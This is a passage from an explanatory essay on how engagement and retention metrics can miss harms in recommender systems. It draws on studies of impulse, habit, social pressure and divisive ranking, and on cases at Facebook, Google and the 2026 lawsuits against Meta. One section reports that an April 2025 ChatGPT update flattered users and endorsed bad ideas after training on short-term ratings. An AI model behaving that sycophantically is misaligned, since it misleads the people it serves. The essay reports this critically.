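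Surrogates also transfer poorly between kinds of experiments, so one that predicts well for notifications may predict badly for ranking. They can also go out of date. A surrogate is more likely to stay accurate when it measures something that causes the long-run effect, as ad quality did at Google. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate any surrogate without running at least a few long experiments.

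### Training systems to bring people back

Forecasts help managers choose among finished changes. Some companies also train the ranking system to raise retention. This is hard because a user's return visit comes late and may follow hundreds of recommendations, any of which could have caused it.

One approach is reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that lead to the highest total of later rewards. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a paper from Pinterest, write the ideal total as

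R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Each R is 1 if the person returns within a set time after a recommendation and 0 otherwise. The number γ, which is at most 1, determines how much later returns count. Ma mentions a 2023 short-video system that directly minimizes the time until people return. Its developers reported results for 150 days, much longer than usual, though Ma doubts that even that was long enough for the mix of users to settle.

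At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues looked for behavior within a session that predicts return visits, and rewarded the system for producing that behavior instead of training it on the visits themselves. Among the people they studied, who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

People who see more pins also click on more, so Wang and colleagues measured actions per pin seen and compared them with each person's usual rate. By this measure, saving pins and exploring a topic in depth were still good signs for this change, but shallow browsing across many topics was a bad one. Before the adjustment, browsing many topics and clicking on many pins had both predicted the change. These are correlations, so a ranking system that produces more saves won't necessarily produce more return visits.

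Live tests of this and similar systems found small gains.

| Platform | What the system learned from | Length of test | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, main feed | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | 3–4 weeks | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Pinterest, notifications | Similar later actions | Not stated | Weekly active users +0.11% |
| A large video-sharing platform | Clicks and views that people regretted | Not stated | Next-day retention up to +0.67% |
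| Kuaishou | Whole viewing sessions | 7 days | Seven-day measure +0.048% |

The video-sharing result comes from *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which defines "tolerance" as continuing to watch something after realizing you don't want it. In the live tests, the ranking system stopped treating such views as ordinary signs of interest. The 0.67% gain was the largest from several deployments. The Kuaishou result comes from *SWIM* (2026), which describes a new way to choose among about 70 candidate lists of videos. Time spent in the app rose by 0.351%, about seven times as much as the retention measure.

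"Retention" in these tests means returning the next day or within a few weeks, so it can count as lost a user who got what they wanted, such as someone who finishes a course on a language app and deletes it. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) compares two kinds of recommendations on the job-matching site Wantedly Visit, one designed to produce the most matches and the other to keep users. It counts previously active users as lost if they didn't visit during the four-week test, which would include anyone who had stopped because they had found a job.

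A system designed for retention can still harm it, as Pinterest found. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for pins that people open and abandon within a second without further action. The main feed's overall figures improved, but when the company measured for longer, retention and engagement were trending downward among less active users. The one-second limit suited regular users, but less active users often saved or clicked after a shorter look. Pinterest lowered the limit for less active users to half a second and adjusted the penalty's weight. In a month-long test, the new version increased time spent by 0.35%, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups.

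## Harms that retention and surveys do not register

A ranking system trained to bring people back serves them well only if they return to things that are good for them. The self-correction argument depends on the same link in its second step, where harm to users later shows up in something the company cares about, such as retention. Clickbait and bad search results fit this pattern because they annoyed people, who then used the product less. But a product can also get worse for people who keep using it every day out of impulse or habit, or because their friends are there.

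### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of impulse. Its starting example is a party guest who has eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. A platform that infers what people want from what they watch can make the same mistake, even if its only aim is to please them.

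In the model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, based on what a visit is usually worth. Once the app is open, the user goes straight on to the next video if the current one appeals to the impulsive self. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
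- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a video triggers the impulse to keep watching, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but impulse keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each takes up time worth W. Therefore:

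Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so a person wants to watch five videos on average and gains 2 from each. The platform then tries videos that are more moreish but otherwise no better or worse.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Value of a session |
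|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, sessions become almost three times as long and lose 90% of their value. The person still opens the app as often as before, because a visit is still worth slightly more than the alternative. At 0.92 a visit would be worth −1.5, so the person suddenly stops coming, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes session length leaves the user with no net benefit.

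An analyst watching this user would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. The analyst could not predict the drop from retention, because the number of visits stays the same while their value falls from 10 to 1.

### What session length cannot distinguish

Suppose the average session grows from five videos to nine. If this happened because moreishness rose to 0.8, the value of a session fell from 10 to 6. If it happened because the videos became more interesting to the reflective self, raising q to about 0.89, the person wants to watch all nine and the value of a session rose to 18. An A/B test that measured average session length would give the same result in both cases.

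The full distribution of session lengths doesn't determine how much sessions are worth either. In the model, exchanging the values of p and q leaves that distribution unchanged but can change the sessions' worth. Sessions average eight videos whether q is 0.8 and p is 0.75 or the reverse, but they are worth 7 in the first case and only 4 in the second.

Engagement can also mislead even when viewers are not acting on impulse. Suppose an instructional video is worth 5 to a viewer and takes time worth 1, for a net gain of 4. If its maker splits it into four videos, each worth 1.5 and as long as the original, the viewer watches four times as much but has a net gain of only 2.

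Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. In another example, the value of each video rises with its moreishness. Engagement and the user's overall value can then increase together up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising while overall value falls. The platform has to find that point without observing value directly.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate unwanted time. A company could ask people how long they had meant to stay. If someone meant to watch five videos and watched nine, they probably watched the other four on impulse. The company could also suggest a break and count how many people leave immediately. But minimizing unwanted time would be a poor goal on its own, because people who never open the app have no unwanted time on it.

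The number of users can also reveal harm, because people with better alternatives leave first. For someone whose time elsewhere is worth 2 per video instead of 1, a session is worth 5 when p is 0 but would be worth −3 when p is 0.8. A long holdout could detect the departure of such people while everyone else stayed. This is the strongest case for self-correction in the model, but it requires the company to look at the number of users. If half the users have the better alternative, raising p from 0 to 0.9 drives away that half and still increases total viewing by 40%.

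A user could also try to teach the system by watching or listening less. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a user who wants calm music while working but listens longer when the service plays a certain artist. Suppose the user listens to 10 songs when offered calm music and 20 when offered the artist. A system that maximizes listening will choose the artist unless the user refuses the artist's music more than half the time. The user has to resist that music repeatedly just to stop the system from offering it.

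Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth and that using the app doesn't change them. If people underestimate how long they will stay, they will keep coming back after visits stop being worthwhile. And if use is habit-forming, a long session today makes another more likely tomorrow.

### Habit and self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) concluded from a 2020 experiment on American adults that social media is habit-forming, that people pay little attention to this, and that they are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, describes the measurements behind these conclusions.

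About 2,000 people installed an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, some of them earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using these apps for 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a difference of about 8%. This remaining difference suggests that using less had weakened the habit.

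Other participants got a tool that let them set daily time limits on each app, effective the next day. 89% used it without being paid to, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always stopped when they wanted to would have no reason to pay for such limits.

The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

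The 31% figure is less certain than the measured effect of the limits, which was about half as large. The researchers guided participants through setting limits, and think that just offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the experiment took place during the pandemic. Short-video feeds have spread widely since then, so the figure could now be higher or lower.

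The usual long-run metrics would not lead a company to fix this problem. The figures imply that the average participant used these apps for about two hours and 35 minutes a day, and would have used them for about an hour and 47 minutes with perfect self-control. Someone who opens an app every day counts as one daily active user in either case. A company that tested easy time limits would see time spent fall and remain lower after 12 weeks. A longer test revealed a gain when Facebook sent fewer notifications, but here it would only confirm that the limits reduced use.

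People can use a product too much and still be better off than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that individual platforms give American users $50 billion to more than $300 billion of value a year. Paying participants to cut back improved their well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits had no clear effect. On these figures, social media still benefits the average user, but less than it would if people found it easier to put down.

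Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. People choosing in advance would want an engaging feature but not an addictive one, though both can increase time spent. This is the same as the difference between q and p, and ordinary usage records can't reveal it.

In 2023, Goodman and colleagues offered people $4 an hour to use Facebook or Instagram less. Paid Facebook users averaged about 30 minutes a day, compared with 80 in the control group. On Instagram, the averages were 17 and 51 minutes. People didn't make up for the lost time after the payments ended. The researchers calculated that Facebook is worth about $3.40 a day to its average user, and Instagram about $2.10.

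These estimates treat what people do as evidence of what they want, so time someone spends on impulse and later regrets can count as a benefit. They also measure what the apps are worth to one person while everyone else keeps using them.

### People who stay because others do

A person may use an app mainly because being the only one without it would be worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* by asking American college students what payment they would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram. The answers could have real consequences, because the researchers could later offer participants money on those terms.

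*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports how the average user in a sample of more than 1,000 students answered questions about a four-week break.

| Who takes the break | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, while others on campus receive the same request | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The user and all other participating students | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

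Someone who would want $55 to leave TikTok by themselves may still be willing to pay for everyone to leave together. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred a campus-wide break from the app even without payment. Among students who didn't use the apps, 83% would have paid for such a break from TikTok and 56% for one from Instagram. Users who wanted an app switched off for everyone most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying on it.

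When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which carry little social pressure, people still wanted to keep them. This suggests that the students weren't simply expressing a dislike of technology companies or a wish for others to look at their phones less. Students might also have doubted that the joint break would happen, as it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023). Participants in the Instagram study put the chance at about 45% on average, and those who considered it more likely were even more in favor of switching the app off.

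The size of the effect is harder to estimate. By the dollar figures, TikTok was less welcome than Instagram. But when the researchers asked users directly, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with only 33% of TikTok users. Perhaps some students would enjoy a month without TikTok but wouldn't want it gone forever. College students also share a campus and a social circle, so they may feel more pressure to join than older people do.

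An ordinary A/B test can't detect this kind of harm, because it changes the product for one person while that person's friends keep using it. A long holdout doesn't help, because fear of missing out brings people back and so raises retention. A company can even improve its figures by making it more unpleasant not to have the product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which mark texts from people who don't use its messaging service and have led some iPhone owners to look down on those people.

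### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's ranking itself, whereas the studies of habit and social pressure concern whole products. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten posts in the person's usual feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order.

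For each post, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. People liked the posts in the engagement-ranked feed slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political posts in the engagement-ranked feed less, by 0.18 standard deviations. An overall satisfaction score would therefore have favored the engagement ranking without showing that people liked its political posts less.

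Posts in the usual feed were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and expressed more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. People felt worse about the other side after reading the political posts in that feed. The comparison feed came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference.

*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar mismatch on X, where the feed favors posts that contradict users' stated values. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, and the system then shows them more of those posts. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues more generally that records of behavior mostly capture fast, emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns what people react to more than what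 they would choose after thinking.

Ranking by what people say they want would fix only part of this. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty posts each person had judged and made a new feed from the ten that person liked best. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers apparently didn't mind them enough to reject them, and the researchers didn't survey the people under attack.

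When several posts had the same rating, the researchers also tried choosing the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced the hostile content without giving people more posts from their own side. The improvement came from adding a goal that wasn't part of users' ratings. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so the test can't show how well this would work on a real platform.

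A feed can also affect people who never see it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what kind of post spreads, which gradually changes what everyone can read. Milli and colleagues' comparison and Facebook's clickbait holdout both miss this effect. If years of engagement ranking had made Twitter's authors angrier, the chronological feed would also have contained angrier posts, and the measured difference between the feeds would understate the effect of ranking.

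### Which signals respond to which harms

The table compares how the usual signals would probably respond to five kinds of harm.

| Harm | Engagement | Retention | Ratings of single items | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | Often rises at first | Falls later if people can leave | Fall | Complaints |
| Regret about time spent | Rises | Falls only when people give up | Fall if the regret is immediate | Asking how long people meant to stay |
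| Habit | Rises | Rises or stays the same | Change little | Limits that people set in advance |
| Harm to other people | Can rise | Changes little | Stay high if the user likes the item | Asking the people affected |
| Changed tastes | Rises | Rises or stays the same | Rise | Comparison with users of the old version, which shows only that tastes differ |

The first row describes the cases in which companies have corrected themselves. A company would have to go beyond its usual metrics to detect regret and habit, but researchers have already used methods that do this. Detecting harm to other people requires information from outside the group whose behavior the company tracks.

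### When the product changes what people want

In preference degradation, people come to want the worse product. For example, a woman's feed might start out half long articles and half short clips, and she gives the articles an average of 4.5 stars and the clips 3. The clips get more clicks, so the feed shifts toward them, and after three years it is 90% clips. By then her tastes have changed, and she gives articles 2.5 stars and clips 4.5.

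| | By her original tastes | By her later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Later feed | 3.15 | 4.30 |

The company sees her average rating rise from 3.75 to 4.30. She also clicks more and visits every day, so the product seems to have improved on all three measures. By her original tastes, her average rating would have fallen from 3.75 to 3.15. The company can't observe that decline because she no longer rates by those tastes.

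But her original tastes aren't necessarily the right standard. Someone who gradually learns to enjoy difficult music might produce the same numbers and be grateful for the change. The ratings show that a person's tastes have moved toward what the product offers, which happens when tastes improve as well as when they decline.

A better survey question might help in some cases. If she still wishes she read more, a question about her reading habits would reveal that, while a star rating for a clip would not. But if she no longer thinks about reading more, or now considers long articles a waste of time, her answers will match her new tastes. She might change her mind after careful reflection, but a routine survey doesn't prompt any.

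This argument is about what the signals can detect. It provides no evidence that such changes are common, and the experiments described here don't establish that either.

Theoretical models show that a company could profit from shifting users' opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models recommendations that can pull a user's opinion away from where it naturally lies. The platform gains most when the user's clicking behavior stays fixed, and least when the user clicks less and less. But when the behavior stays fixed, the user's own benefit can be negative. The model assumes that recommendations move opinions, so it can't show how often they do.

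Survey results can also have several explanations. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a 2026 poll, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% prefer the algorithmic feed and 38% the chronological one. These people may have come to like algorithmic feeds through years of use, or they may have become heavy users because they liked such feeds from the start. A single poll can't show which explanation is right.

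Some evidence suggests that changes in behavior fade. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most of the reduction in use had disappeared six weeks after the payments ended. Milli and colleagues note that the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps after up to three months. None of these experiments measured people's tastes directly or came close to testing how several years of use affect them.

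### Judgments from outside the product

A defender of the self-correction argument can reply that people also form their tastes outside any single app. They have friends, try rival products, read press criticism and sometimes take a break, so they would have other standards by which to notice if a product were making their tastes worse.

The student experiment partly supports this reply. Many people who used Instagram every day still said they would prefer a world without it, so using the app had not made them approve of it. In the Mozilla Foundation's study of YouTube, people likewise described watching "guilty pleasures" that they didn't want the site to recommend again.

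Breaks let people compare life with and without a product. Allcott and colleagues cite one experiment in which four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and another in which five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05. These small averages count against the idea that most users would find, if they stopped, that the product had made their lives much worse. But a month may be too short to recover an old interest, and people on a break still miss out on what their friends are doing on the app.

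Few people arrange such a test for themselves. Allcott and colleagues report that most major platforms and devices offer time limits, but that people rarely use them, partly because companies put them deep in settings menus. The high take-up in their experiment suggests that many people would reconsider their use if prompted. But about 42% of participants didn't want to change their phone use. Most of them may have been content, but they would have given the same answers if their standards had changed.

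Users have many rival products to choose from, but these offer limited contrast. When Goodman and colleagues paid people to use Instagram less, 19% of the time saved went to YouTube and 10% to TikTok. Someone who switches from one short-video feed to another has little chance to rediscover that they enjoy something else. Offline activities offer a better comparison, but they took up only 29% of the time saved.

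Friends can notice a change the user has missed, but only if they haven't changed in the same way. Friends are also one of the main reasons people stay on a platform. The clearest outside judgment in the student experiment came from people who didn't use the apps, and a company's retention figures and user surveys don't include them.

Even when people can still judge a product independently, the company has to receive that judgment and act on it for the product to improve. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube's feedback buttons to reject videos they didn't want, but this had little effect on its recommendations. Some tried logging out or creating new accounts instead. The press and the courts can convey such judgments more forcefully, as in the 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over addictive design, but a company that responds to a lawsuit is reacting to outside pressure rather than to a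 decline in its own metrics.

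## When companies act on long-run evidence and when they do not

A company that has traced a harm to its own proxy metric still has to decide whether replacing the metric is worth it. The decision was easy for Instagram when it stopped sending digests to people who would have opened the app anyway, because it lost nothing by doing so. The decision is harder when a company loses something now and gains only later, or when most of the gain goes to users.

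### Comparing a present loss with a future gain

Let L be the profit a company gives up in the first year by switching to a better target, and g the additional profit it earns in each later year. Money that arrives later is worth less to the company, so it discounts the gains at a yearly rate r. If it counts n years of gains, switching is in its interest when

g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)ⁿ > L

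Suppose a video site loses $100 million in the first year after demoting clickbait, then earns an extra $30 million a year because fewer viewers quit. The table uses invented figures and a 10% discount rate to show how circumstances affect whether the change pays off.

| Situation | First-year loss | Later gain per year | Years counted | Present value of gains | Does switching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
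| Patient managers | $100 million | $30 million | 10 | $184 million | Yes |
| Impatient managers | $100 million | $30 million | 3 | $75 million | No |
| Impatient managers, and annoyed viewers can easily leave | $100 million | $50 million | 3 | $124 million | Yes |
| Patient managers, but viewers have nowhere else to go | $100 million | $10 million | 10 | $61 million | No |
| Patient managers, but a rival still offers clickbait | $200 million | $30 million | 10 | $184 million | No |

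Competition can strengthen or weaken the financial case for removing clickbait. Removing it saves the company more money if clickbait drives viewers to a better site, but costs more if many viewers enjoy clickbait and follow it to a rival.

A team whose bonuses depend on this year's figures may oppose the change even if the company would profit from it, because those figures would include only the $100 million loss.

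The company is also less certain of the gain than of the loss, because it can measure the loss within weeks but has to forecast the gain. If the patient managers think there is only a 50% chance that the gain will appear, its expected value falls to $92 million and they keep the clickbait. A long holdout can change their decision by confirming the gain.

User value counts in this calculation only if it affects profit. If viewers would be much happier without clickbait but would keep watching either way, g is zero.

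### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over videos and articles that people watched or read passively. He wrote that he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall, but that the change would be good for the business in the long term. At the end of the month, he told investors that earlier changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, an average of about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

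Zuckerberg could be patient because he controls a majority of shareholder votes. Investors who disliked the announcement could sell their shares but not replace him. The lost minutes may also have cost Facebook little money, since its revenue grew by 37% that year.

Facebook measured a tiny gain in users' satisfaction and no change in their well-being. Ranking changes rarely have a detectable effect on such broad measures, so these results don't prove that this one failed. But Facebook gave up a clearly measurable amount of user time for a benefit to users that it could barely detect.

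The company also had a commercial motive. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal, based on leaked documents, that comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. Some staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

The new target was still a form of engagement. According to the Journal, Facebook gave a like one point, a reshare without text five points, and a "significant" comment 30 points. A post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 significant comments earned 310, even if the commenters were arguing.

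Facebook's researchers later found that the change had harmed public debate. One internal memo said that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told the company that they had begun posting more attacks because of the new ranking. One Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. These are the parties' own explanations, and they may have preferred to blame the algorithm rather than themselves.

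Facebook's response was slow and partial. Its staff proposed removing the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and in spring 2020 the company did so for political and health content. According to an internal note quoted by the Journal, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the fix to other content if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to raise political posts in the feed. Two other platforms represented at their workshop also had special ranking rules for political and health content.

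Facebook accepted a drop in the time users spent on it in 2018, but was then reluctant to accept a drop in the metric that had replaced time spent. Once teams work toward a new proxy, correcting it looks to them like a loss, just as abandoning the old one did.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable chatbot

OpenAI reversed a mistake much faster in April 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

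OpenAI's updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and users soon posted examples online. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the launch. It later wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

People can enjoy a flattering answer without wanting an assistant that flatters them all the time, so ratings of single answers were a poor guide to how people would feel about the whole product. OpenAI could easily correct the problem by restoring the previous version. It did so in response to public complaints, which worked only because the flattery was obvious enough for users to notice within days.

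### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook tested a change that mostly benefited people other than the reader. It had asked users whether individual posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to be rated "bad".

In November 2020, The New York Times reported, based on internal documents, that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts. In the first test, people saw less of the objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to a summary on the company's internal network, the results were good except for the fall in visits, which "motivated us to try a different approach". In a second test, Facebook applied a milder demotion to a larger set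 of posts. More of the objectionable content stayed in the feed, but visits didn't fall, and the company approved this version.

The Times account doesn't include the size of the fall or the length of the first test. If the test lasted only a few weeks, the loss might have been temporary, like the one Facebook saw when it sent fewer notifications. In that case Facebook abandoned a change that could have made up for its early loss. If the loss was permanent, the company made the right commercial decision, because no future gain would have offset it.

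A permanent loss is plausible, because these posts don't necessarily disappoint readers the way clickbait does. Someone who enjoys an unfair attack on a political opponent may rate it as bad for the world and still come back to read more like it.

The milder demotion was still better than doing nothing. Facebook was willing to reduce harmful content, but only up to the point where visits began to fall.

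### Google's search and ads teams

Google faced a similar conflict in 2019, this time between a quarterly revenue target and the quality of its search engine. On February 5, ads executive Jerry Dischler sent colleagues a confidential email about a "search revenue code yellow" ("code yellow" is Google's term for an urgent problem). Growth in the number of searches had slowed and Google wanted to know why, according to Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'*.

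Ben Gomes, who then led Google Search, wrote the next day that his team was "getting too close to the money". He thought the team was right to aim for more searches and more users but was getting too involved with ads. He mentioned the rival search engine DuckDuckGo and concerns about privacy, and wrote, "We need to retain users for the long run."

Gomes objected partly to the metric. In another email that year, he wrote that his team could easily increase the number of searches in the short term by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. Bing's bug had also increased searches by making the product worse. When Gomes testified in Google's antitrust trial in 2023, he said the company would never do such things.

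The ads team had a shorter deadline. In a 2019 email quoted by Search Engine Journal, Dischler wrote that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". He added that this wouldn't be enough and the best chance of "making the quarter" was to get more searches from Chrome as soon as possible. He also described how disappointed the teams would be if Google fell short.

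These emails became public because the US government had sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Google replied that it had won about 90% of the market with a better product, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The emails show that the head of search thought the company was giving short-term growth too much weight, and that a colleague was asking for more searches to meet a target a few weeks away. They don't show that Google made its results worse.

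In 2020 Gomes moved to another job at Google, and Prabhakar Raghavan, who had led the ads business, took charge of search as well. Google's critics often call this a victory for the ads side, though a reorganization can have many causes.

### Whether worse search results would cost Google revenue

In 2020, Google studied how much it would lose by making search worse. Judge Amit Mehta cited the study in August 2024, when he ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He wrote that it showed Google would not lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since a company with strong rivals would have to worry that its users might leave.

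If the study was right, g is close to zero for many improvements to Google's results, and under the self-correction argument the company has little reason to make them. Google's earlier cut in mobile ads was different because it lost income directly when users ignored ads.

A study of this kind may have missed slower effects. Poor results might damage Google's reputation over several years or help a new rival become established. Microsoft's experiment with worse Bing results is also a reason for some caution about Mehta's inference, because most users hardly reacted even though they could easily switch to Google. People may not notice a decline.

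Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the industry and credited thousands of skilled engineers. He didn't find that Google had let it decay. Google evidently kept improving search after the study suggested that it could earn as much without doing so. It may have done so out of professional pride, or because it feared future competitors more than current ones.

### The Los Angeles verdict

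A court can impose a cost on a company for keeping a harmful design that would otherwise cost it nothing. In the earlier example, a company whose viewers had nowhere else to go would have gained only $10 million a year by removing clickbait, so it kept the clickbait. If lawsuits over clickbait would cost it another $10 million a year on average, removing it would be worth $123 million in total, enough to make the switch profitable.

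On March 25, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and Google-owned YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers argued that features such as autoplay led to longer and less intentional use. They avoided blaming the companies for what other people had posted, because a 1996 law, Section 230, protects platforms from such claims.

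According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), KGM testified that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child and that it had worsened her depression. IBTimes UK reports that she started at six, joined Instagram at nine, and once spent more than 16 hours on it in a day.

Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury internal Meta documents about time spent and young users:

- In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing users' time by 12% the following year (Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026)).
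- A slide deck on Meta's strategy for 2017 described time spent as a "top line goal" and children under 13 as a "big bet", according to MLex.
- A 2018 document said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens" (Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026)). Instagram's minimum age is 13.
- Other documents gave figures for daily time on Instagram of 40 minutes in 2023, rising to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that these were targets.

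Zuckerberg testified that he had stopped giving teams goals for time spent and that he assumed "if something is valuable, people will do it more" (California Insider, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*). Most of the internal documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, which partly supports him. The figures for 2023 to 2026 suggest that Meta kept tracking time closely, whether or not teams still had goals for it.

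Meta's lawyers pointed to an abusive home environment as an explanation for KGM's problems. YouTube argued that it is a video service, not a social media platform. The judge denied both companies' requests for a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July.

The verdict is weak evidence about the average user because the jury had to decide what caused one person's suffering, with several possible causes and no comparison group. The documents are better evidence of what Meta was trying to increase than of how the increase affected people.

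Meta earns more than $6 million in 20 minutes. But The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* puts the number of claims in the related federal litigation at 3,000, which would cost $18 billion at $6 million each. Many of those claims may be weaker, and some will never reach a jury. In July, a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

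### The states' case against Meta

A larger case opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first to go to trial. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks. One exhibit was a 2016 email that described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent".

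The trial ended without a verdict. On August 26, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, agreeing to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. It admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge had approved the agreement by the next day. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, and Florida was still pursuing its own case in November.

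Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

- Facebook and Instagram together have a default limit of two hours a day, which teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission.
- Most of both apps is unavailable by default between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Most notifications are silent during school hours.
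- Teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalized recommendations.

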